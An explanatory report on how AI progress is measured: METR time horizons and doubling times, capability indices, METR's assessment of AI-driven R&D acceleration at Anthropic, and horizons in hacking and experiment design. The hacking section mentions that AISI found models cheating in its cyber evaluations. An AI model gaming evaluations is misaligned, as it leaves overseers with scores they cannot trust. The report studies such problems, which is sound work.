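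Estimates of the doubling time are steadier over a longer gap between models' releases, because the same error is a smaller share of the total growth. The doubling time between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, which came out nine months later, is 3.8 months under TH1 and 3.7 under TH1.1.

The doubling time depends on the start date even when the tasks stay the same. Under TH1.1, the March and November 2023 versions of GPT-4 have almost the same horizon, so the first eight months of the "since 2023" period show almost no progress. Starting in 2024 excludes those months, which helps explain why the doubling time drops from 131 days to 89. METR gave no interval for the 89-day figure, which is based on the fewest models.

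### Claude Opus 4.6 reaches the end of the suite

On 20 February 2026 METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart with a horizon of about 14.5 hours. The newsletter post *The scariest chart in AI* described this as nearly two full working days of expert labour and warned that the interval around the estimate extended to 98 hours. No task in the suite was longer than 30 hours, so that upper limit reflected how little METR knew about the model.

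On 3 March METR corrected the mistake in its regularization, and the estimate fell to 12 hours. The penalty had discouraged steep curves, so all the fitted curves were a little too flat. When a model solves most of the suite, nearly all its data lie above 50%, and a flatter curve through them falls to 50% at a longer task length, which gives a longer horizon. Weak models got shorter horizons instead, so the mistake made the overall trend slightly too steep, though the same penalty had done little harm to METR's estimates for older models.

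METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explores how far other reasonable choices would move the estimate. In one test, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The change only added successes, yet the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. In the real data, Opus 4.6 sometimes fails very easy tasks. A logistic curve gives such failures a very low probability unless it is fairly flat, so a few of them flatten the whole curve, which raises the 50% horizon. Without them, the curve could be steeper. The 80% horizon, which is closer to what most users need, nearly doubled to over two hours.

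METR also tried giving all models' curves the same slope. It then removed one family of tasks at a time, refitted each type of curve and checked how well the curves predicted the removed results. Curves with a shared slope predicted them best, which makes it more likely that the slow growth in Opus 4.5's 80% horizon came partly from noise in its fitted slope.

The results also depended heavily on a few tasks. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five RE-Bench research problems. When METR left out the public tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, nearly all of it because of RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one problem that Opus 4.5 had never solved, and on three others success rates rose from 25–50% to 86–100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that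 the model had memorised the answers. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is just unusually good at optimisation problems like those in RE-Bench.

Finally, METR examined errors in the task lengths. It compared repeated baselines of the same task and found that about 80% of individual times were within a factor of three of the true length. For estimates made without a baseline, the factor was four. Such errors tend to make the longest tasks look longer than they are. There are fewer 40-hour tasks than 10-hour ones, so a task listed at 20 hours is more likely to be an overestimated shorter task than an underestimated longer one.

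Because METR can't remove these errors, it added more in simulations, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to estimate the horizons with no error. This gave a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes for Opus 4.6. The method is rough, and METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

| Calculation | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| First estimate, February 2026 | about 14 h 30 min |
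| After the March correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Same slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusted for errors in task length | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task length | 5 h 20 min |

The lowest of these is almost equal to the lower end of METR's 95% interval for the corrected estimate, which ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR still thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than the choice of method.

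These differences are large enough to affect whether progress appears to be accelerating. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, whose horizon was about five hours. If the horizon rose to 12 hours, the doubling time was two months. If Opus 4.6's horizon is really 7 hours 11 minutes and Opus 4.5's is still about five hours, the doubling time is nearly five months. Lee thought the high result for Opus 4.6 had contributed a lot to the impression that progress was accelerating. He quoted David Rein's warning on Twitter, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

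Opus 4.6 could still be much better than its predecessors despite the uncertainty. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. In March, she called her software forecasts far too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), though she did not take the 12-hour figure literally. She gave two arguments that do not require a precise horizon. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and four of them reliably. Agents had also built a web browser or a C compiler, with flaws, which would have taken a person weeks or months.

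By May the suite could no longer reliably measure the best model. METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at roughly 16 hours and added a notice to its chart: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, a newsletter post about the result, described a weekend of argument on Twitter over whether AI was "taking off", a question the data couldn't settle. METR also listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as recent models without a time-horizon estimate, and advised readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

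### The November 2026 update

METR's next suite, TH2, adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Kinniment and colleagues published the TH2 results on 20 November 2026, estimating a doubling time of 3.6 months.

The new doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is less of a change than it seems. It is longer than the 89 days TH1.1 had given for models since 2024, and almost identical to the 109 days that the original suite gives for the same period. The seven-month figure from March 2025 was an average over six years, and by the end of 2025 METR's data already showed much faster growth in the most recent part. Comparing 3.6 months with seven therefore doesn't show that progress doubled in speed in 20 months.

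Longer tasks also make METR rely more on estimates of task length. At the $50 to $100 an hour that METR paid its contractors, a successful attempt at a 100-hour task would cost $5,000 to $10,000, and many people would give up before the end. Tom Cunningham's warning that a consistent error in the estimated lengths can distort a short trend therefore also applies to TH2. Suppose METR had estimated the longer tasks at twice their true length, so that the newest models' horizons were twice as long as they should be and the oldest models' were correct. A measured doubling time of 3.6 months would then really be 4.0 months if the trend covered three years, or 5.1 months if it covered one.

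The open-ended part of the update covers work that no automatic test can grade. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR staff did not consider any of the designs useful, but that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". These findings are compatible if a design can clear the bar without being useful to METR.

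METR also had models score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people. Both tasks matter for automating AI research, where someone has to decide which experiments are worth doing and whether an argument holds up. Opus 5.5's rise past the bar is an improvement, but it can't be converted into a doubling time because the grades have no unit. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The 3.6-month doubling time therefore can't be assumed to apply to them. The poor results don't show that judgment has stopped improving either, since the evaluation designs got better within a year.

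### Whether progress really sped up

METR's original report suggested that doubling might have sped up in 2024, to once every three to five months, but it had only six data points. The case is now stronger. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, Opus 4.5, released nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, would have had a TH1.1 horizon of about 146 minutes. Its measured horizon was 320 minutes, and even the lower end of its interval was 170. TH1 could not have excluded the old rate, because its interval for Opus 4.5 began at 110 minutes. This comparison is not a formal test, because it treats Sonnet's horizon as exact, but the two suites agree closely on the growth between these models.

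Errors in task length are also unlikely to explain this part of the speed-up. In METR's simulations, they made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5. They mattered most for Opus 4.6, so the apparent further jump in early 2026 is much less certain than the faster growth of 2024 and 2025. But the simulations don't cover a consistent bias in the estimated lengths, and the flat stretch in 2023 may still make the change of slope look sharper than it was. METR gave a similar warning in a separate study of Anthropic, where progress on the company's benchmark index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports METR's caution that growth between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow.

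A plausible cause is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training reinforces whatever led to success. It works best when a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, so it should help most on tasks like METR's automatically scored programming tasks. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures that concentrate on those two fields, but none on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models no external tools and is less like recent reinforcement learning. This fits the explanation, but Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change there would have been hard to detect.

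If this is the cause, the faster growth may not last. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post about TH1.1, predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computation. For example, if reinforcement learning used 1% of a company's training computation, the company could increase it tenfold while raising the total by only 9%. If it used half, a tenfold increase would require 5.5 times as much computation overall. A company can make the smaller increase within months, but the larger one has to wait for new chips and data centres.

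The argument assumes that gains depend mainly on how much computation goes into reinforcement learning. Better methods or the use of AI in AI research could keep progress fast after the cheap increases in computation run out. METR's November update shows growth of about tenfold a year, with no sign of a return to the old pace. A smaller slowdown would be harder to see, because METR changed its tasks between January and November, and its previous change of tasks had changed the estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 by more than a month.

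## Capability indices and the reported acceleration at Anthropic

METR's finding that Anthropic has been progressing 1.9 times as fast comes from a capability index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Researchers can add harder benchmarks to an index as models improve, so it is less likely to run out of difficult tasks than METR's suite was in spring 2026. However, index points are harder to interpret than hours because they have no obvious meaning.

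### How many benchmarks become one score

The best-known index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. A single score is possible because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, much as people who do well on one part of an IQ test tend to do well on the rest. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, an essay on the limits of such scales, gives the formula:

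score = σ(α · (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function that METR also uses. The slope, α, describes how sharply scores on the benchmark rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 1, a model scores 73% when its capability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% when it is two units above, and 27% when it is one unit below.

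Unlike METR, Epoch AI has no human completion times, so it must infer the difficulty of the benchmarks from the same scores it uses to infer the capability of the models. This works only because the models' benchmarks overlap. Suppose an old model and a new one have no benchmark in common, but a third model shares one with each. On the easier benchmark, the old model scores 27% and the third model 73%, a gap of two units of capability if the slope is 1. On the harder one, the third model scores 27% and the new model 73%, another gap of two units. The new model is therefore four units above the old one, and the formula predicts that the old one would score about 5% on the harder benchmark.

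In practice the slopes are unknown too, so Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. By Lewis's count, Epoch's data cover about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, but the typical model has been tested on only a minority of the benchmarks. So some of the links between old and new models are weak.

The formula doesn't fix the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. On an earlier version of the scale, GPT-5 had 2.7 points. Zero has no special meaning, so a model with 300 points would not be twice as capable as GPT-5.

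On any one benchmark, each extra point multiplies a model's odds of success by the same factor, so steady exponential growth in the odds appears as a straight line on the index. The best models' scores have roughly followed such a line, apart from a bend in 2024. If the line becomes twice as steep, the yearly gain in points has doubled, which doesn't mean that capability has doubled. For example, if a company's best model scores 150, its best model a year later would score 165 at a rate of 15 points a year, or 180 at 30 points a year.

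Epoch AI tested for an acceleration by fitting several kinds of curve to past results and comparing how well each predicted results left out of the fit. The three measures that sped up were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon and an index of maths benchmarks. Epoch AI attributes the faster growth to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

### Converting points to doublings

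People often convert index points into time horizons because hours are easier to picture. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, cites a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. If the index rises by r points a year, the doubling time in months is

d = 12 · 5 / r = 60 / r.

Epoch AI's two reference models give a rough value for r. GPT-5 came out about thirteen and a half months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scores 20 points higher, a gain of about 18 points a year. At that rate, the rule gives a doubling time of 3.4 months. The conversion is at least plausible, because 3.4 months falls between METR's TH1.1 estimates of 4.3 months for models since 2023 and 2.9 months for models since 2024, though those are for 50% success. This is a weak test, because two models make a crude trend and the rule comes from models that METR had measured.

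The rule is riskier for the newest models. Naam reports that Benjamin Todd, the founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's index to estimate that the most powerful models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. METR's TH1.1 suite has no task longer than 30 hours, so it could not have confirmed the estimate.

### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, the AECI, which includes models it has not released. Todd's best guess is that the AECI contains more coding and agent tasks, while Epoch AI's index depends more on maths at the top of the range.

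The AECI attracted attention in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview two months after Claude Opus 4.6. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd read Anthropic's chart as showing about six months of progress in those two months. Yet outside estimates of the model's score on Epoch AI's scale put it on the existing trend. A reader of Todd's post pointed out that these estimates were converted from Anthropic's own scores, so both results came from the same data.

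The two results can both be right because they compare different things. Anthropic's chart compares Mythos Preview with earlier Claude models, while the trend on Epoch AI's scale is based on the best models from all companies. Todd notes that Anthropic had been lagging on the ECI, so Mythos Preview could be an unusually large improvement for Anthropic but a typical one for the field.

The size of the apparent acceleration also depended on where the new trend was assumed to begin. When Anthropic fitted two straight lines that met at Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. When the lines met at Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.3. The second result depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.7, a smaller model that Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was in line with the earlier trend.

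Mythos Preview is also a test of the five-point rule. Six months of progress at the old rate is about 8 points, or 1.6 doublings. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about an hour, so the rule predicts about three hours for Mythos Preview. Naam's version of METR's chart shows four hours. Todd had predicted about six hours from the correlation between METR's results and Anthropic's index, so the conversion can easily be wrong by a factor of one and a half, even for a model METR has tested.

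Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance, catching up, and an unusually large increase in training computation. Mythos Preview cost users about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggests it was about five times larger, and Anthropic could not repeat such an increase every two months. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, not help from AI. By autumn, METR had reached a different conclusion about what caused Anthropic's progress.

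### What METR found at Anthropic

METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a summary by the blogger thezvi, reproduces METR's list of the information it could see. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The list includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, computing use, staff numbers, records of efficiency gains and about 15 interviews with key staff.

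METR estimated that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). It described this as roughly two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year. The table converts the estimate into doubling times, using Anthropic's 15.5 points a year as the earlier rate and applying the five-point rule. METR did not publish this conversion.

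| Rate compared with before October 2025 | Points a year | Implied doubling time of the 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 15.5 | 3.9 months |
| 1.5 times (lower end of interval) | 23 | 2.6 months |
| 1.9 times (central estimate) | 29 | 2.0 months |
| 2.8 times (upper end of interval) | 43 | 1.4 months |

The central estimate implies much faster growth than the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues published two weeks later. Their update covers only public models, whereas METR's assessment covers one company and includes models that outsiders can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the codenames of three of these models, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October.

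The case for a faster trend depends a good deal on unreleased models. Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's estimate was higher because it added newer, unreleased models. Thezvi argues that the public models alone could fit a single step up at Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old rate. That step, six months of progress in two, would add four months to the year's total and make that year's progress about 1.3 times the old rate, which is less than METR's figure. The rest of the acceleration has to come from other models, and public results alone give weaker grounds for believing in a lasting change.

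METR's overall judgement was more cautious than the statistical interval. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times that rate. It also limited this conclusion to "well-specified tasks".

CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI but stressed that this estimate was uncertain. If the 80% is a share of the extra growth, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase (from 1 to 1.9), and progress without it would be about 1.2 times the old rate. METR heard that the help came mainly from AI assisting researchers, not from models doing research by themselves. Staff also gave very high estimates of their own productivity, but METR treated these as very weak evidence. METR thought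 other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, which is consistent with Anthropic's claim that human research produced the Mythos jump.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure properly. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information to remove most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, though he said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

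Even the full evidence might not settle the question, because METR and Anthropic researchers were both uncertain how to interpret much of it. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also mentions disagreements within METR's team. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models, and it was willing to contradict Anthropic, its host. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

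### Other explanations for the acceleration

According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but both could be right, because a company can hire faster or run more experiments while its training computation grows at the same pace as before. The two accounts may also overlap, because an economist would count money spent on running Claude for Anthropic's researchers as an input, while METR would count it as a contribution from AI. Naam adds that the economists' analysis does not establish how much of the gain came from AI.

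Naam also thinks that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. A company that starts behind can copy known methods, so its scores may rise faster than the frontier's until it draws level. Catching up probably explains part of the Mythos jump, but it is unlikely to explain all of METR's estimate. For that, Anthropic would have had to be about 11 months behind in October 2025, which is how much progress at 1.9 times the old rate gains on a competitor that keeps to the old rate. But the next month it released Claude Opus 4.5, which had a longer time horizon than GPT-5. Anthropic may have been further behind in maths, which counts for more on Epoch AI's index, but Todd guesses that the AECI gives more weight to coding.

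The slow baseline that METR warned about could also explain part of the acceleration. If the normal rate were 20% higher than the one METR measured for 2023 to 2025, the acceleration would fall from 1.9 to 1.6 times. The baseline period doesn't look slow for the field as a whole, since most of it came after Epoch AI's index began rising faster in 2024. But Anthropic could still have had a slow period.

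Anthropic may have become better at raising scores on its index than at improving its models generally. Companies use internal benchmarks to decide which training methods to keep, so they can end up favouring methods that suit those benchmarks even without training on the questions. According to Infobae, METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate the real improvement. Testing the models on benchmarks that Anthropic doesn't use would help show whether this has happened, but outsiders can't do so until the models are released.

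### Whether capability has a unit

Gregory Lewis argues that even a perfect set of benchmarks could rank models but couldn't show how much better one is than another, because capability has no interval scale. On an interval scale such as Celsius, equal steps represent equal amounts, so warming from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as warming from 20 to 30. A claim of acceleration needs such a scale because it compares a gain among weaker models with a later gain among stronger ones. For example, if each point above 155 represented half as much real improvement as each point below it, every model would keep its rank, but an apparent doubling of the rate of improvement from that point on would disappear.

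The ECI's equal steps come from its logistic formula. A rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark counts as much as a rise from 73% to 88%. If scores rose in a straight line with capability, the first gain would count about one and a half times as much as the second. Lewis notes that the index's developers tried a straight line with a floor and a ceiling, and it fitted the data about as well. He considers this a minor problem because the choice of curve changes the gaps between particular models but not the broad trend.

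He is more concerned that benchmarks change along with the models. In the earlier example with three models, a slope of 2 on the harder benchmark would halve the gap between the third model and the new one. Epoch AI estimates the slopes, but it can separate steeper benchmarks from better models only by assuming that scores on every benchmark follow a curve of the same basic shape. Lewis found that benchmarks released since 2024 are on average about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. Many of the newer benchmarks test maths, coding or multi-step reasoning, and they appeared around the same time as reasoning models. The 2024 bend may therefore come partly from testing models on what they had just become good at. Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive, because the formula may have accounted for the steeper slopes correctly.

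The index has also differed from people's impressions. In an early version, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was about twice the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, though many users had found the later step less impressive. The researchers suggested that the models released in between had made GPT-5 feel like a smaller step, and that the data on GPT-3 were sparse. Lewis argues that the formula determines the sizes of the gaps, so there was little reason to expect them to match how impressed people felt. If he is right, the mismatch is poor evidence that users had misjudged GPT-5.

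### Whether time horizons avoid the problem

Lewis denies that a model with twice the time horizon is twice as capable, though he accepts that time horizons have a real unit and a real zero, which seems to exempt them from his objection. He points out that METR's results look much the same when measured by the number of tasks each model solved. Each additional 6% of the suite solved corresponds to roughly one doubling of the horizon, so steady gains in the share of tasks solved become exponential growth in hours.

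He suggests that this happens because the time people need rises exponentially with a task's difficulty. An adult who knows the multiplication tables can answer a question from them in a second or two, but might need weeks with a textbook to solve a problem from a doctoral maths exam. Few people would conclude that a doctoral student is many thousands of times better at maths than that adult. Studies of response times support the general idea, since differences in ability tend to multiply the time people take. On this view, the exponential curve describes how people's working times vary with difficulty as much as it describes AI progress.

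Treating hours as a direct measure of capability also implies, strangely, that the step from Claude Opus 4.5, at about five hours, to Opus 4.6, at about twelve, was larger than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. The noisy estimate for Opus 4.6 makes this example more extreme, but any quantity that doubles every six months grows more in its latest seven months than in its whole previous history.

Lewis also doubts that METR's curve independently confirms the 2024 acceleration in the ECI. METR's shortest tasks, the one-step software actions, make up about a quarter of its suite, and the curve steepens at about the point where models have solved them. If long tasks are chains of steps, as Ord proposes, a small improvement on each step greatly improves performance on the whole task. For example, raising a model's success rate on each step from 90% to 95% raises its success rate on a 20-step task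 from 12% to 36%. Steady progress could therefore look faster once models reach the longer tasks. This might help explain the 2024 bend, but not an acceleration at Anthropic since October 2025, because its models had moved beyond the one-step tasks long before.

The best reply to Lewis is that time horizons measure something useful, even if they don't measure capability in general. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so the length of a job that a model can complete matters whether or not anyone can define intelligence. Lewis thinks this reply helps only a little, because economic value depends on many other things. He compares horizons with sprint times, which are exact but don't determine a footballer's transfer fee. He also notes that AI coding tools changed the way many programmers work without any matching break in METR's curve.

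That is a good argument against inferring economic value from the chart, but it doesn't affect the narrower claim that models now complete longer tasks of the kind METR tests. That claim also doesn't depend much on the logistic formula, since anyone can check whether a model solves about half of a set of two-hour tasks.

Lewis regards economic measures as the least bad summary of AI progress, and money does have a unit. Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark, and by his count the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the combined growth rate would rise as Anthropic's share of the total increased, even if neither company grew any faster.

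METR's estimate for Anthropic is easier to test when expressed in hours. If the AECI has been rising 1.9 times as fast and the five-point rule still holds, the 80% horizon of Anthropic's best models should have doubled about every two months since October 2025. METR could check this on its longer tasks without deciding what a unit of capability is, but it would need reliable data on how long those tasks take people.

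## Doubling times for other skills and for efficiency

Researchers can calculate time horizons for any tasks if they know how long the tasks take humans. Beyond METR's software suite, they have published doubling times for hacking and for choosing scientific experiments. Other doubling times describe efficiency, meaning how much computation, memory or money it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. Many of these are also three or four months, so they are easy to confuse with METR's figure.

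### Time horizons in other fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) estimates time horizons on nine existing benchmarks, with almost no new testing. METR chose benchmarks that had public scores for many leading models and some way to estimate how long the tasks take people.

Many of the benchmarks had no human baselines, so METR estimated how long the tasks would take people. Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 competition maths problems and got 24 right. For LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, he used about 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard puzzles, based on how long such puzzles had taken him when he was preparing for job interviews. For OSWorld, which tests whether a model can operate a desktop computer, METR divided the length of the human demonstrations by 0.72, because people succeeded on only 72% of the tasks.

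Most published scores are a single percentage for the whole benchmark, which isn't enough to determine both a model's horizon and the slope of its logistic curve. In these cases METR assumed the average slope from its own suite and found the horizon that would produce the published score. For multiple-choice questions, it also allowed for lucky guesses.

On METR's own suite, this shortcut usually gave horizons within 25% of the originals. It works badly when a model solves nearly everything. If every task in a benchmark takes people 30 minutes and a model scores 90%, the assumed slope gives a horizon of over six hours. If the true slope is twice as steep, the horizon is under two hours. LiveCodeBench has a steep slope, and the shortcut greatly exaggerated the horizon of OpenAI's o4-mini on it. METR had separate scores for LiveCodeBench's easy, medium and hard puzzles, so it could estimate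 the slope and avoid the error.

In science questions, maths contests and programming, horizons were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. METR's software result was in the middle of this group, which is good evidence that it was not peculiar to METR's tasks. Horizons for operating a computer or a website were 40 to 100 times shorter, or about two years behind, but grew at a similar rate. Part of that gap may come from poor tools, since OSWorld found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the failures it sampled.

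Tesla's driver-assistance software, FSD, improved much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months. METR used owners' reports of how far the car went before a driver had to take over. Like Ord, METR assumed a constant failure rate, so an average of 100 minutes between takeovers gives a horizon of 100 · ln 2, or 69 minutes. Owners may use the software mostly where they trust it, and METR thinks that Waymo, which doesn't publish the necessary data, is probably far ahead of Tesla. The 20-month figure therefore may not apply to self-driving in general.

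METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. But people tend to build benchmarks for skills that look likely to improve soon. Management and nursing, which METR names as the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, barely feature in any of the nine benchmarks.

### When longer tasks are not harder

A time horizon makes sense only if models fail more often on longer tasks. They do on programming puzzles, but the pattern hardly holds for questions about videos. On the benchmark Video-MME, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that decline gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video, which is a poor measure of the model's ability, and METR left the benchmark out of its main results.

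METR suspects the reason is the number of steps, which Ord's account of failure also relies on. A longer programming job usually has more steps, but a question about an hour-long film may depend on just two or three moments, as a question about a short clip might. To check whether irrelevant footage was hiding a real effect, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, a benchmark that marks the relevant parts of each video. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by about 0.9 percentage points, and the confidence interval included zero. The length of a video is also a poor guide to human effort, because a viewer can skip through it. The time people take to answer might still predict difficulty, but METR couldn't find measurements of it.

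Price can also fail to predict whether a model succeeds at a task. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs that resemble METR's tasks, o1's success had no significant relation to the price of the job, so a "dollar horizon" for that benchmark would be meaningless.

### Hacking

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the most detailed time horizon estimates outside METR's. Its tasks involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. Experts made timed attempts at over a third of the tasks, and AISI relied on experts' time estimates for the rest. It mainly reports the 80% horizon and limits each model attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

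In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months. The summary of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December, was less specific, giving eight months as the doubling time for "performance in some areas". By February 2026, AISI's estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published that May. Leaving out any single model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon over the same period.

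Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then scored well above the trend, and AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of faster growth. Its suite, like METR's, no longer had enough hard tasks. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did so for five of them.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from the summer of 2026, compares the limit of 2.5 million tokens with one of 50 million. The higher limit raised the best horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 and made the past year's trend about 60% steeper. Agents need more tokens for tasks that take people longer, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. It lowers newer models' results the most, because they make better use of long runs.

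If the doubling time is 4.7 months at the small budget, a slope 60% steeper at the large one implies about 2.9 months. This conversion is rough, because the 4.7-month figure comes from a different period and a 14-hour horizon is longer than any task in the suite. The small budget also has some justification, since it kept results comparable between models, and a user who pays for tokens may prefer to stop early.

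The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, used METR's method with ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. Two groups have now found rates close to METR's in hacking, but this is a fairly weak test of whether the pattern is general, because hacking relies on programming and METR's own suite includes security tasks. AISI also announced in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations. Any cheating that the scorers missed would make the measured horizons too long.

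The latest result came on 1 December 2026, when, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre announced that two models had solved the hardest hacking test AISI has built. This is strong evidence of progress, but we can't calculate a doubling time from a single test that models either solve or don't.

### Choosing experiments

Research requires deciding what to try next, and *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is designed to measure that skill separately from programming. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while another model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. The eight machine-learning problems are secret, but in the published example of the format, the model must choose the best training text for a small language model from a large, messy collection. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours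 on one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip.

They recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and used the best human attempt on each as the baseline. A model's compute multiplier is

m = (computation the expert needs) / (computation the model needs)

for the same score. If the expert takes 40 hours to reach a score and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

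The multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). Jaffe and Sherburn find the same break when they plot the multiplier against the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of time. One doubling took 15.7 index points before the break and 4.6 after it, so faster growth in the index can't fully explain the shorter doubling time.

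Jaffe and Sherburn also compared models' final scores, regardless of how quickly the models reached them. On a scale where a crude solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1, scores doubled every 14.6 months, with no significant break in the trend. Over nine months, that trend gives a gain of only about 1.5 times, while the recent efficiency trend from the same runs gives an eightfold gain.

Diminishing returns can explain the difference. Suppose the expert scores 1 and each doubling of computation adds 0.1 to the score. A model twice as efficient as the expert would then score 1.1, not 2. A laboratory short of chips would care about the efficiency, but someone waiting for better results would notice the final score.

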